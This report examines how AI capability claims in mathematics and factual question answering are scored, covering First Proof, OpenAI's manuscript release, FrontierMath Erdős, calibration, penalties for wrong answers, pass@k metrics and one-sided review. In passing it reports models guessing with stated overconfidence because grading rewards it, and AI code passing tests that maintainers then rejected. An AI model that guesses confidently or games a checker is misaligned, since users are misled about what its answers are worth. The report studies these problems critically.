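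The ten out of ten in October combined results from more than one system. To get it, a user would have had to run those systems on the problems and then work out which proofs were correct, a job for which First Proof brought in thirty expert reviewers. The combined score does show that at least one of the tested systems solved each problem in October, whereas in June there were three problems that none of the four systems solved.

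Less flattering headlines were also possible. Together, the five systems got 23 of 50 solutions right, or 46%. Only four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, so at most four were both correct and properly credited. Siege declined to submit solutions to half the problems, so its score was 30% of all ten or 60% of the five it submitted. First Proof reported in its own headline that the open-weight entrant, a model anyone can download and run, solved none of the problems and that frontier systems solved "up to 9/10", which at least makes clear that nine is a maximum.

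Later entrants can complicate the comparison further. *Continual Graph Memory* also reports a run of its own harness, Ansatz, on the same ten problems, graded by a language model. The paper notes that this grader compared Ansatz's results with the published answers and did not review the proofs. A system can state the right theorem without proving it, so a score from such a grader should not be compared with the reviewers' nine.

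### What else changed between the rounds

| | February | June | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the systems | Participants | Organizers | Organizers |
| OpenAI's model | Unreleased, still in training | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | GPT-6 Astra |
| Human help during the test | Some | None | None |
| Longest human proof | 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Marking | Informal discussion | Four grades | Scores from −1 to 1 |
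| OpenAI's score | "At least five" (its own estimate) | 4 to 5 | 7 |

The last two rows do not establish that outside marking lowered OpenAI's score in June or that the penalty for wrong answers raised it in October, because almost everything else changed as well. In February an unreleased model had help from OpenAI's staff, while in June a public product worked alone. Before the June test, the organizers also tried candidate problems on several other models, which solved none of the ten problems that were used. The organizers dropped two candidates whose answers followed too easily from published work.

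First Proof reports that ProofCouncil and the OpenAI model each gained two problems between June and October. That gain is measured from the upper end of the June ranges, and from the lower end it would be three. Each round also has only ten problems, so scores can change by chance. A system with a steady 60% chance of solving each problem would gain two or more from one round to the next about a quarter of the time.

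Better models are still the most likely explanation. The limit on proof length rose, which if anything should have made the October problems harder, and OpenAI's score went up while the cost of its run fell from $117 to $36. But to learn how much the new marking contributed, the organizers would have to mark the same proofs under both the old and new rules.

### OpenAI's 372 open problems

Unlike First Proof's problems, which all had known solutions, the problems in work OpenAI published on October 6, eight days before the third round's results, had none. The release contained 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), and an unreleased internal model produced the results. OpenAI said the results "either resolve or make substantial progress on" the problems and that almost all came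 from a single AI agent with a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put full solutions at 63% and special cases at 27%. That is about 234 problems solved in full and 100 in part, with about 37 in neither group.

OpenAI's wording is accurate, but it has the same structure as "correct or nearly correct" in the invented engineering test, and readers tend to overlook the second half. Leech and colleagues do so themselves when they write, in the same summary that gives the 63%, that the model claims to have solved 372 of the 4,000 problems it was set. The published results cover about 9% of those problems, and the full solutions about 6%.

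A partial result, however, differs from a near miss. A correct proof of a special case deserves full marks for the weaker statement it proves, while a flawed proof of the whole conjecture proves nothing until the flaw is fixed. The special cases in OpenAI's release therefore need accurate labels rather than partial credit.

Competent mathematicians also routinely produce partial results, as the work behind two First Proof problems shows. Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, who contributed problem 3 in June, had proved their inequality for probabilities up to 10^−46, although one might suspect that it holds up to 1/3. They relied on a weak form of another conjecture, which mathematicians have only partly settled in almost 40 years. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy, who contributed problem 6, proved a special case of their result in 2020 and realized in 2023 that they could prove something stronger.

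The most admired result in OpenAI's release is partial. It concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros (the points where it equals zero) determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros lie in a vertical strip of width 1, and the Riemann hypothesis, then unproved, places them all on the line down the middle. Earlier work had excluded zeros only from a narrowing sliver at the edge. OpenAI's model proved that none lies to the right of 7/8. By symmetry, none lies to the left of 1/8, so the result rules out a quarter of the strip. The number of primes below *x* therefore differs from the predicted number by at most roughly *x*^(7/8).

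The proof is 199 pages long and has a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich, who wrote that a human who did this would receive "an instant Fields Medal". Yet a strict count of full solutions would give the model no credit for it. Other special cases may be worth very little. Mathematicians judge partial results one at a time, largely by what they make possible, and no fixed fraction of a mark could replace that judgment.

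The zeta result is also unrepresentative of the rest of the release. Leech and colleagues point out that, according to OpenAI, it did not come from the standard procedure. An article that reported it alongside the average cost of a result, or the claim about a single prompt, would pair the best result with the effort behind an ordinary one.

Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the results have a Lean proof. Their summary is about the 372 problems, so this would mean about 156 problems. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), summarizing a report in The Verge, says that OpenAI had formalized the main results of 300 out of 719 manuscripts, which is also 42%. The percentage therefore seems to describe manuscripts, and it may not hold for problems because one problem may have several manuscripts.

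For the rest, readers have to rely on the written argument. OpenAI's notes on the release warned that results without a Lean proof might contain errors, according to *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026). On October 7 the company withdrew three manuscripts because of a single wrong sign, which invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. By October 10 it had repaired another 14, which Leech and colleagues call normal for mathematics at this level.

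Three withdrawals out of 722 is a very low rate, although few specialists can have read much of the release in four days. The three papers failed together, which matters more when counting successes. Because some papers rely on others, the 722 manuscripts are not 722 separate pieces of evidence about the model. The proof about Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, for example, depends on two other new results in the release.

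### Successes without failures

Disclosing that 4,000 problems were attempted is unusual, because developers who announce that a model has solved an open problem rarely say how many others it tried. The mathematician Terence Tao complained about this in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, saying, "Successes are announced and failures are not." *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), which quotes the lecture, calls such announcements "a numerator without a denominator". Tao also objected that developers often leave out the number of attempts and the cost, that outsiders cannot tell how much human experts guided the work, and that parts of a solution may already have been in the literature.

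OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, presented ten new results, but what they imply about the model's chances on a similar problem depends on how many problems it tried. Ten solutions in ten attempts would give a mathematician with such a problem reason for optimism, while ten in a thousand would suggest a 1% chance of success. OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000. In his blog post *1st August 2026*, Willison (2026) took that as the cost per problem and remarked that there was no news of how many problems OpenAI had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution.

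One correct proof is enough to show that AI has solved a given problem, even if the developer doesn't report how many other attempts failed. But a capability claim is usually about how well AI will do on new problems, and failures matter as much as successes when judging that.

By October OpenAI had partly addressed the complaint. It had consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians, and in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* it says it published statistics on the number of problems attempted, estimates of the computing power used and summaries of the model's reasoning on ten results. It says the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, but that average leaves out the problems where the model got no result. If the model spent as long on each of those, the total comes to about 32 hours per published result.

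A total alone also doesn't show how hard the problems were. Leech and colleagues contrast the 9% with a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. Without comparing the two lists of problems, nobody can tell whether the model did worse or the problems were harder.

### Fixing the list beforehand

FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark from Epoch AI, deals with this by fixing its list of problems before testing any model. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that catalogs questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom picked 68 of the 652 that were still open in August 2026, choosing those he considered the most interesting and difficult. A model gets one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and three days. It must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, and every failure counts toward its score. It gets no partial credit, even for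 showing that the conjecture would follow from a famous unsolved problem.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* reported the first results on September 1, 2026. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, or 3%. Two other OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and two from Anthropic (Claude Fable 5 and 5.1) solved none.

Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different setups, and the number of problems solved at least once rose to five, or 7%. It published these attempts in a separate table and kept 3% as the headline score because the extra runs had not followed the protocol. It still reported the extra runs because a solution to one of these problems interests mathematicians regardless of how it was obtained.

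The extra runs also show how much failed attempts add to the cost of a result. The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five problems solved. An announcement that mentioned only the successful attempts could have reported the lower costs without giving any false figures.

Even with a fixed list, someone has to decide what counts as one problem. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project that ran an AI agent on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine of them. The nine statements belong to seven problems, because some problems have several parts or versions. The agent unambiguously resolved only four of the seven. Whether it resolved a fifth depends on how one reads the word "density". It settled two of the three parts of the sixth, and only a variant of the seventh.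 The score could reasonably be reported as nine, seven or four. FrontierMath Erdős has a milder form of this ambiguity, since its 68 conjectures cover 65 numbered problems. Three of the conjectures propose different values for the same unknown number, so a model that proved any one of them could easily disprove the other two.

A proof can be much longer in Lean than in prose. An OpenAI model's solution to a famous Erdős problem, about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane, took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove from first principles a deep result that the paper could cite. A model might find a correct argument but run out of money before formalizing it, and the benchmark would record a failure. Adamczewski and Bloom accept that their scores may therefore substantially understate mathematical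 ability. First Proof's referees can accept a proof in prose, but Adamczewski and Bloom object that refereeing is subjective and has to be repeated for every new system.

The 3% is also a score on hard problems. Bloom had criticized using his whole website as a benchmark, partly because many of the problems that AI had solved were obscure and could be solved with small changes to known techniques. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) takes the opposite approach and tests models on randomly chosen conjectures. Bloom's list is a better guide than a random sample to how a model would do on a conjecture that specialists care about, but a worse guide to how it would do on a typical one.

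Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by October 29, many of them at once in OpenAI's October release. That is 25% of the list in about two months, but it does not replace the 3% as any model's score because it counts solutions by anyone, human or machine, at any cost and after any number of attempts. This makes it closer in kind to First Proof's ten out of ten. The published solutions will also end up in training data. Once a model has trained on all 17, Epoch AI can compare it fairly with older models only on the remaining 51.

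## What low confidence excuses, and what it does not

A wrong answer can also seem forgivable because the model was unsure of it, no matter how far the answer was from the truth. Before accepting that excuse, it helps to know how the model's uncertainty was determined.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The correct date is in the autumn. A user who asked once would have seen a date with no sign of doubt, and would have had to ask again to find out that its answer changed.

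### Three kinds of confidence

Stated confidence is what the model writes about its own answer, such as "80% sure".

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, so a researcher can estimate its confidence in an answer by combining the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The researcher can also show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability of the token "True".

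Agreement is the share of repeated attempts that produce the same answer. DeepSeek-V3's agreement on the birthday was one in three.

Stated confidence, token probabilities and agreement across attempts can conflict. A model may write "95% sure" beside an answer that it produces in only three out of ten attempts. Users see stated confidence if the model includes it in the reply, but they usually don't see token probabilities, and agreement can't be measured until someone runs more attempts. "The model had low confidence" may therefore describe a warning that the user read or a number that a researcher calculated later.

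### How well confidence matches results

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. To measure this, researchers often group the answers by confidence and find the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of right answers. The expected calibration error is the average of those gaps, weighted by group size, and a perfect score is zero.

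Stated confidence tends to be too high. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to describe themselves consistently, cites a growing body of work that finds systematic overconfidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, gave a near-maximum figure more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. Larger models were also overconfident on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, note that every score reported when they wrote was below 30%, and that most models had calibration errors above 70%, which are only possible if a model gets most questions wrong while claiming to be nearly certain.

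The calibration of a confidence score based on token probabilities depends heavily on how the score is computed. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested small open models on multiple-choice science questions. For an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, using the probability of "True" gave a calibration error of 0.34, while using the summed log-probabilities of the answer's tokens gave 0.58. For Microsoft's Phi-2, the same two methods gave 0.06 and 0.13. Evidently, we can infer little about one model and method from a good result with another.

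Agreement between a model's answers doesn't guarantee that they are correct. A model that has learned the wrong formula may make the same mistake every time.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared agreement, stated confidence and the probability of "True" on OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, using 50 of the GPQA science questions. It scored how well each ranked right answers above wrong ones, with 0 meaning no relation. Agreement scored 0.31, stated confidence 0.21 and the probability of "True" 0.19, but with only 50 questions the differences could be due to chance. Stated confidence did better than agreement on a measure of how errors fall as the least confident answers are discarded. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the model got few questions right, and its stated confidence was usable in only 3 of 50 cases, where it averaged 92%. The paper concludes that none of the three is reliable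 enough alone to decide when a model should decline to answer.

Other comparisons disagree about which type of confidence is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites three of them. Tian and colleagues (2023) found stated confidence better calibrated than sampled probabilities, Ni and colleagues (2024) preferred token confidence for less common questions, and Xiong and colleagues (2024) preferred agreement. The 2026 paper finds that the best type can change with the method of measurement, even when the answers stay the same.

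Training can make calibration better or worse. Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding right answers and giving nothing for wrong ones. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that this often damages calibration because wrong guesses carry no penalty, and that adding a reward for accurate confidence improves it. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested another kind of calibration training, using a mixture of agreement and stated confidence. This training reduced calibration error from 17.6% to 9.7% on questions like those in the training data, and from 30.5% to 18.2% on unfamiliar ones. Even after training, the error on unfamiliar questions was slightly larger than the original error on familiar ones.

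Most of these experiments used small or older models, so they are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026. They do show that a developer can't assume a model is well calibrated, and has to measure calibration for the model and the kind of question in its claim.

### "It was unsure, so the error hardly counts"

Low confidence can excuse an error only if the user was able to see it. A firm that builds a bracket from a wrong load calculation gets no benefit from a low probability in the developer's logs. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) notes that a model can earn a good calibration score and still make many avoidable errors if its confidence never changes what it outputs. Kalai and colleagues (2026) point out that some users disregard even visible warnings, so it may be better to withhold the answer.

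A model's low confidence must also help the user find its errors. Suppose Model A and Model B each answer 100 questions, get 60 right, and assign 30% confidence to all 40 wrong answers. Model A assigns 90% confidence to all its right answers, while Model B assigns 90% to half of its right answers and 30% to the other half.

With one confidence figure per answer, the Brier score is the squared gap between that figure and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so a model that always says 50% scores 0.25. The averages for the two models are:

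Model A: (60 × 0.1² + 40 × 0.3²) ÷ 100 = (0.6 + 3.6) ÷ 100 = 0.042

Model B: (30 × 0.1² + 30 × 0.7² + 40 × 0.3²) ÷ 100 = (0.3 + 14.7 + 3.6) ÷ 100 = 0.186

The excuse of low confidence applies equally to both models, because neither was more than 30% confident in any of its errors. But only Model A's low confidence separates its wrong answers from its right ones. A user who discards the answers Model A gave with 30% confidence removes 40 wrong answers and no right ones. Doing the same with Model B would discard 30 right answers along with 40 wrong ones.

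| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Share right at 90% confidence | 60 of 60 | 30 of 30 |
| Share right at 30% confidence | 0 of 40 | 30 of 70 |
| Brier score | 0.042 | 0.186 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.18 | 0.12 |

Model B is better calibrated than Model A, because its 30% answers are right 43% of the time, which is closer to 30% than Model A's 0%. Yet Model A is more useful, because the user can correct for its fault by reading "30%" as "wrong". Good calibration is therefore not enough for low confidence to excuse an error. A model that gave 60% confidence for every answer would be perfectly calibrated on this test but would not help the user find the errors. Kalai and colleagues give a more extreme example, a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence, so its calibration error is zero.

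The Brier score, where lower is better, penalizes both faults. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports a Brier score for token probability on unfamiliar questions of 0.312 before the calibration training and 0.228 after it. A constant confidence of 50% would have scored 0.25, which is better than the model's score before the training.

Finally, anyone who discounts unsure errors has to discount unsure successes too. If a developer forgives every error at 30% confidence but keeps every right answer, both models appear to be 100% accurate, with 60 successes and no failures. If the developer instead sets aside all answers at 30%, Model A keeps 60 right answers out of 100 and Model B keeps 30. The total stays at 100 because a question is still unsolved if the model's answer was too doubtful to use.

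Even Model A's low confidence only limits the harm from its errors and doesn't increase the number of problems it can solve. The user can rely on 60 answers and take the other 40 questions elsewhere, which is much better than getting 40 unmarked errors. A fair claim would be that the model solves 60% of the questions and flags its errors.

OpenAI's first-round entry to First Proof comes close to meeting these conditions, although the confidence was the staff's rather than the model's. OpenAI's public warning covered all six proofs it thought likely to be correct, not only the one that failed.

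### Why models guess

Right-or-wrong grading gives one mark for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability *p* of being right scores *p* marks on average by answering and none by declining. Guessing therefore raises the expected score whenever *p* is above zero, even for a birthday picked at random, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which admitting ignorance could score lower than a fair answer with factual errors. They argue that such scoring keeps models guessing, because developers use benchmark scores to choose between versions of a model.

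The other half of their explanation, besides grading, is that some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, appear only once in the training data and follow no pattern that would let a model work them out. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, a model that has had only its initial training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to decline such questions, but this will often lower its accuracy score.

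The 2026 paper contains a good example. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, two OpenAI models gave these results:

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

o4-mini's accuracy was nearly five points higher than GPT-5-mini's, even though it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues then told both models that only right answers would earn credit and that they should guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, while o4-mini's was 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini had been declining some questions it could answer correctly. Its caution was still justified, because fewer than one in ten of its additional answers were correct.

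### Making a wrong answer cost something

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold, *t*, in the question. A right answer earns 1 mark, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*).

To see where that penalty comes from, call it *L*. A model with probability *p* of being right can expect to earn

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

by answering. At the threshold, where *p* = *t*, answering should be worth exactly as much as declining, which is zero. So *t* = (1 − *t*)*L*, and *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*). Raising *p* above *t* increases the expected gain and reduces the expected loss, so answering pays only above the threshold.

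With *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2, and the 2026 version has 3.) If a model is 80% likely to be right, answering earns it an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 marks. At 70%, the average is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model should decline. The invented engineering model, with 62 right answers and 35 wrong ones, would score 62 − 105 = −43, which is lower than the 0 a model would get for declining all 100 questions.

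An equivalent rule gives three quarters of a mark for "I don't know" and nothing for a wrong answer, even a near miss. This is also partial credit, but the model gets it for declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues concede that dividing answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" ignores the size of an error. An engineering answer that is 2% off loses as much as one that is 200% off.

The rule also works only if the model's confidence is accurate. Suppose a model has 80% confidence in answers that are right only 60% of the time. It will answer, since 80% is above the threshold, and lose an average of 0.6 marks each time (0.6 − 0.4 × 3).

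The leading models of early 2026 had this problem. Kalai and colleagues tested four of them on SimpleQA with a penalty of 1, for which the threshold is 50%, both with and without telling them the rule:

| | Accuracy, no rule stated | Net score, no rule stated | Net score, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
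| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Claude Opus 4.5 rises from last place on accuracy to second on net score, then returns to last when the researchers tell the models the scoring rule. The researchers used default settings and warn that this is not a controlled comparison. When they told the models that a wrong answer would lose either 3 or 9 marks, all four scored below zero and would have done better by declining every question.

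Whether to state the scoring rule depends on what the test is for. Stating it lets the test measure whether a model can adjust to the stakes, but users rarely specify a threshold when they ask a question, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests AI products that answer questions from a collection of documents. It deducts 4 marks for a wrong answer, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at 80%, but doesn't tell the products about the penalty, in order to measure their ordinary behavior. First Proof, by contrast, used negative marks to encourage systems to hold back wrong answers.

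### Which model leads when errors cost marks

A well-known ranking already includes a penalty of this kind. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. Its net score, on a scale from −100 to 100, adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for a refusal.

The penalty for wrong answers changed which model led the AA-Omniscience benchmark at its launch. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, followed by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Opus got only 36% of the questions right. Its hallucination rate, the share of questions answered wrongly among those it did not get right, was 48%. It therefore answered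 about 31% of all the questions wrongly, for a net score of about five points. Nearly every other model gave more wrong answers than right ones.

The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first on both accuracy, at 79%, and net score, at 67. Those figures imply that it answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly, which is more than half of those it failed to get right. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each.

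A model that refused every question would have a hallucination rate of 0%, so a low rate doesn't prove that a model knows much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate. But for a user who can't check the answers, the rate may matter more than first place in the net score. If the penalty for each error were 9 points instead of 1, Fable 5.2's net score would fall to about −29, unless it declined to answer more often. A company that advertised its lead on this benchmark would be relying partly on the choice of a one-point penalty.

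Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on this test a 10% weight in the company's overall index and avoiding hallucination a 5% weight. This partly does what Kalai and colleagues want, which is to penalize errors in the scores that developers already compete on, not only in specialist tests.

### The doubt that repeated attempts conceal

Some headline scores come from many attempts at each question. The measure called pass@k counts a question as solved if at least one of *k* attempts is right. If each attempt has the same probability *p* of being right, and the attempts are independent, then all *k* fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so

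pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that is right 5% of the time per attempt has a pass@64 of 1 − 0.95^64, or about 96%. On average, about 3 of its 64 answers to a question are right. Measuring agreement among the answers would reveal the model's very low confidence in the right one, which the 96% does not show. Using pass@64 also applies the lopsided excuse described above, because the metric ignores the 61 errors and gives full credit for a single success.

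Random guessing can do well on pass@64. It scores almost exactly 100% on questions with four options. On birthdays it scores about 16%, compared with 0.3% for a single attempt.

Still, pass@64 is informative when something can pick out the right answer. In mathematics, the proof checker Lean can reject 61 faulty proofs and keep a sound one, so the failures waste only time and money. Someone trying to break into a computer network can also tell whether each attempt worked. For either user, pass@1, the share of tasks solved with a single attempt each, would understate what the model can achieve. But the developer should report the number of attempts, since at a 5% success rate per attempt, the first success takes 20 attempts on average.

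The checker has to be very good if right answers are rare. Suppose it accepts every right answer but also 1% of wrong ones. If the model is right 5% of the time, the first answer the checker accepts will be right about 84% of the time. If the checker instead accepts 10% of wrong answers, that figure drops to about 34%. Software tests are imperfect checkers too. METR found that maintainers rejected about half of the AI-written code that had passed tests.

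Without a checker, the user has 64 answers and no way to choose among them. Getting 64 different diagnoses does not help a patient, even if one of them is probably correct.

One way to choose is to take the most common answer. The measure called cons@k (short for consensus) counts a question as solved only if that answer is right. It needs no outside checker, so it describes something that any user could do by paying for *k* attempts and counting the results. No simple formula gives cons@k from *p* alone, because it also depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. In these examples the attempts are again independent:

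| Answers to one question | Right per attempt | pass@64 | cons@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice among four options | 25% | Almost 100% | 25% |
| One particular wrong answer appears 20% of the time | 5% | 96% | Under 1% |
| No wrong answer appears more than 10% of the time | 40% | Almost 100% | Over 99% |

The last row shows a legitimate use of repeated sampling. The model is wrong more often than right, but its wrong answers vary, so the correct answer is still the most common and wins a vote. In the middle row, voting lowers accuracy because the model's most common answer is wrong. The three pass@64 scores are nearly the same, so a buyer could not use them to choose among these models.

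A lack of consensus can also be a reason to decline. Kalai and colleagues had each of their four models answer every question twice and give no answer if the two replies were inconsistent. For Gemini 3 Pro, with no rule stated, this cut accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61 but raised the net score from 0.43 to 0.52. A developer that cared only about accuracy would reject the change, although it makes the answers more reliable.

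A cons@64 score uses 64 attempts at each question, so it's unfair to compare one model's cons@64 with another's pass@1. Critics made this complaint about a launch chart for xAI's Grok 3. Averaging the results of several runs still gives a pass@1 score, because every failed attempt lowers the average. Artificial Analysis does this for some of its benchmarks.

A model that averages 5% on a test has a pass@64 of 96% only if it has a 5% chance on every question. If it always solves 5 questions out of 100 and never solves the others, its pass@64 is 5%, and more attempts won't raise it. The gap between pass@1 and pass@64 therefore helps show whether the model's failures are occasional or permanent, which is useful to developers deciding what to train next.

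A user who needs the same task done correctly every time has the opposite concern. Artificial Analysis scores its data analysis test with pass^5, which requires a model to succeed on all five attempts. A model with a 90% chance of success on each independent attempt would have a pass@5 of 99.999% and a pass^5 of 59%.

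## Excusing failures without questioning successes

A developer can excuse a wrong answer by citing low confidence, a sound method, an ambiguous question or a mistaken answer key. Any of these excuses can be valid, but answers marked correct have similar problems, and a developer who checks only the failures will end up with a score that is too high. People who have staked their reputation on a prediction seem prone to this kind of one-sided checking.

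### Forecasters who were "almost right"

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied how political experts explain their failed forecasts. For Study 2 of *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses* (1998), he collected experts' five-year forecasts on the Soviet Union, South Africa and Canada, then interviewed them again after the five years had passed. Among other things, he asked how strongly they agreed that the alternative outcome had almost happened.

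In each country, someone whose forecast had failed could argue that it nearly came true. Someone who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power could point to the hardliners' coup of August 1991, which collapsed within days. Someone who had expected white-minority rule to survive in South Africa could say that its end depended on two unusual leaders, Mandela and de Klerk. Someone who had expected Quebec to leave Canada could point to the 1995 referendum, in which the province's voters rejected independence by 50.6% to 49.4%.

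These are the average ratings for "it almost happened", where a higher number means stronger agreement:

| | Experts whose forecast was wrong | Experts whose forecast was right |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 7.0 | 4.1 |
| South Africa | 7.1 | 4.5 |
| Canada | 7.6 | 6.8 |

For the experts who had been right, agreeing would have meant admitting that they were nearly wrong, and on the Soviet Union and South Africa they mostly declined. The difference for Canada is not statistically significant, probably because the referendum result was hard to dispute. No vote count shows how close the Soviet coup came to succeeding, so the experts were freer to choose the answer that suited them.

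The experts also seem to have lost little confidence after being wrong. In the later interviews, those whose forecasts had failed rated their confidence in the thinking behind those forecasts at 6.5 on average, compared with 6.8 for those whose forecasts had come true.

Tetlock cautions that such defenses may be justified. History happens only once, and the coup may really have come close to succeeding. An expert who drops a sound theory after one piece of bad luck also makes a mistake. The ratings show that the two groups judged the same events differently, but not which group judged them better. The successful forecasters may have been the ones who misjudged how close they came to failing.

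Tetlock studied political experts, so applying his result to AI developers is an inference. It is plausible because a company that announces a capable model has also made a public prediction, with more money at stake. But a developer has less reason to rely on opinion, because it can give a model the same question again, which is impossible with an event like the Soviet coup. Developers do sometimes question their successes, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its claim to have probably solved one of the First Proof problems.

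### Managers who took luck for safety

Safety researchers use "near miss" in almost the opposite sense, for an event that could easily have ended in disaster but by chance did not. This report calls such events narrow escapes instead. The closest equivalent in AI testing is the lucky pass.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that organizations learn from obvious failures but not from narrow escapes, because managers count the escapes as successes and feel safer afterwards. In their first study, students and people working for NASA each read one version of a story in which a space project manager's decisions led to a success, a narrow escape or a failure. Participants rated the manager similarly after a narrow escape and a clean success, and clearly lower after a failure.

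The second experiment tested whether narrow escapes change what people do next. Participants controlled a Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive on when a severe storm was likely. Dillon and Tinsley showed everyone the same data on failures, but only one group got a final paragraph about earlier narrow escapes when driving through storms. In *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2011), Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen report that about three quarters of that group chose to drive on, compared with 13% of the other group.

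Both groups put the risk of failure at 40%, but the participants who had read about the rover's escapes were more comfortable with that risk. Driving on would have been easier to defend if the escapes had led them to lower their estimate, since a rover that has survived several storms may be tougher than its engineers thought.

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found the same pattern with other hazards, including hurricanes and deep-water oil drilling. The effect depended on how people interpreted the near miss. People who saw it as a disaster that did not occur took more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. These later studies share two researchers with the original, so they are weaker evidence than independent replications would be.

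None of the participants was marking a model's answers, but the experiments suggest that developers might overlook lucky passes, even without wanting to mislead anyone, because a success gives them no reason to check it.

### What one-sided review does to a score

A one-sided review rechecks only the answers marked wrong. A two-sided review rechecks the answers marked right just as carefully.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 70 of them correctly. The grader fails 5% of the correct answers and passes 5% of the wrong ones. On average, it passes 66.5 correct answers and 1.5 wrong ones, for a first score of 68.

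The developer now rechecks the 32 failures without making any mistakes. It finds the 3.5 right answers among them and marks them correct, which raises the score to 71.5. The 1.5 wrong answers that passed still count as correct because nobody has rechecked them. Rechecking the passes too would correct those errors and bring the score down to 70.

| Answers rechecked | Right answers with a mark | Wrong answers with a mark | Score |
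|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5 | 1.5 | 68 |
| Only those marked wrong | 70 | 1.5 | 71.5 |
| Only those marked right | 66.5 | 0 | 66.5 |
| All | 70 | 0 | 70 |

A critic who rechecks only the successes makes the mistake in the third row, and understates the model's ability.

The one-sided review in this example did some good, since 71.5 is closer to the truth than 68 was. Whether that happens depends on the model. If a share *p* of the answers is truly right and the grader errs at rate *e* each way, the first score is

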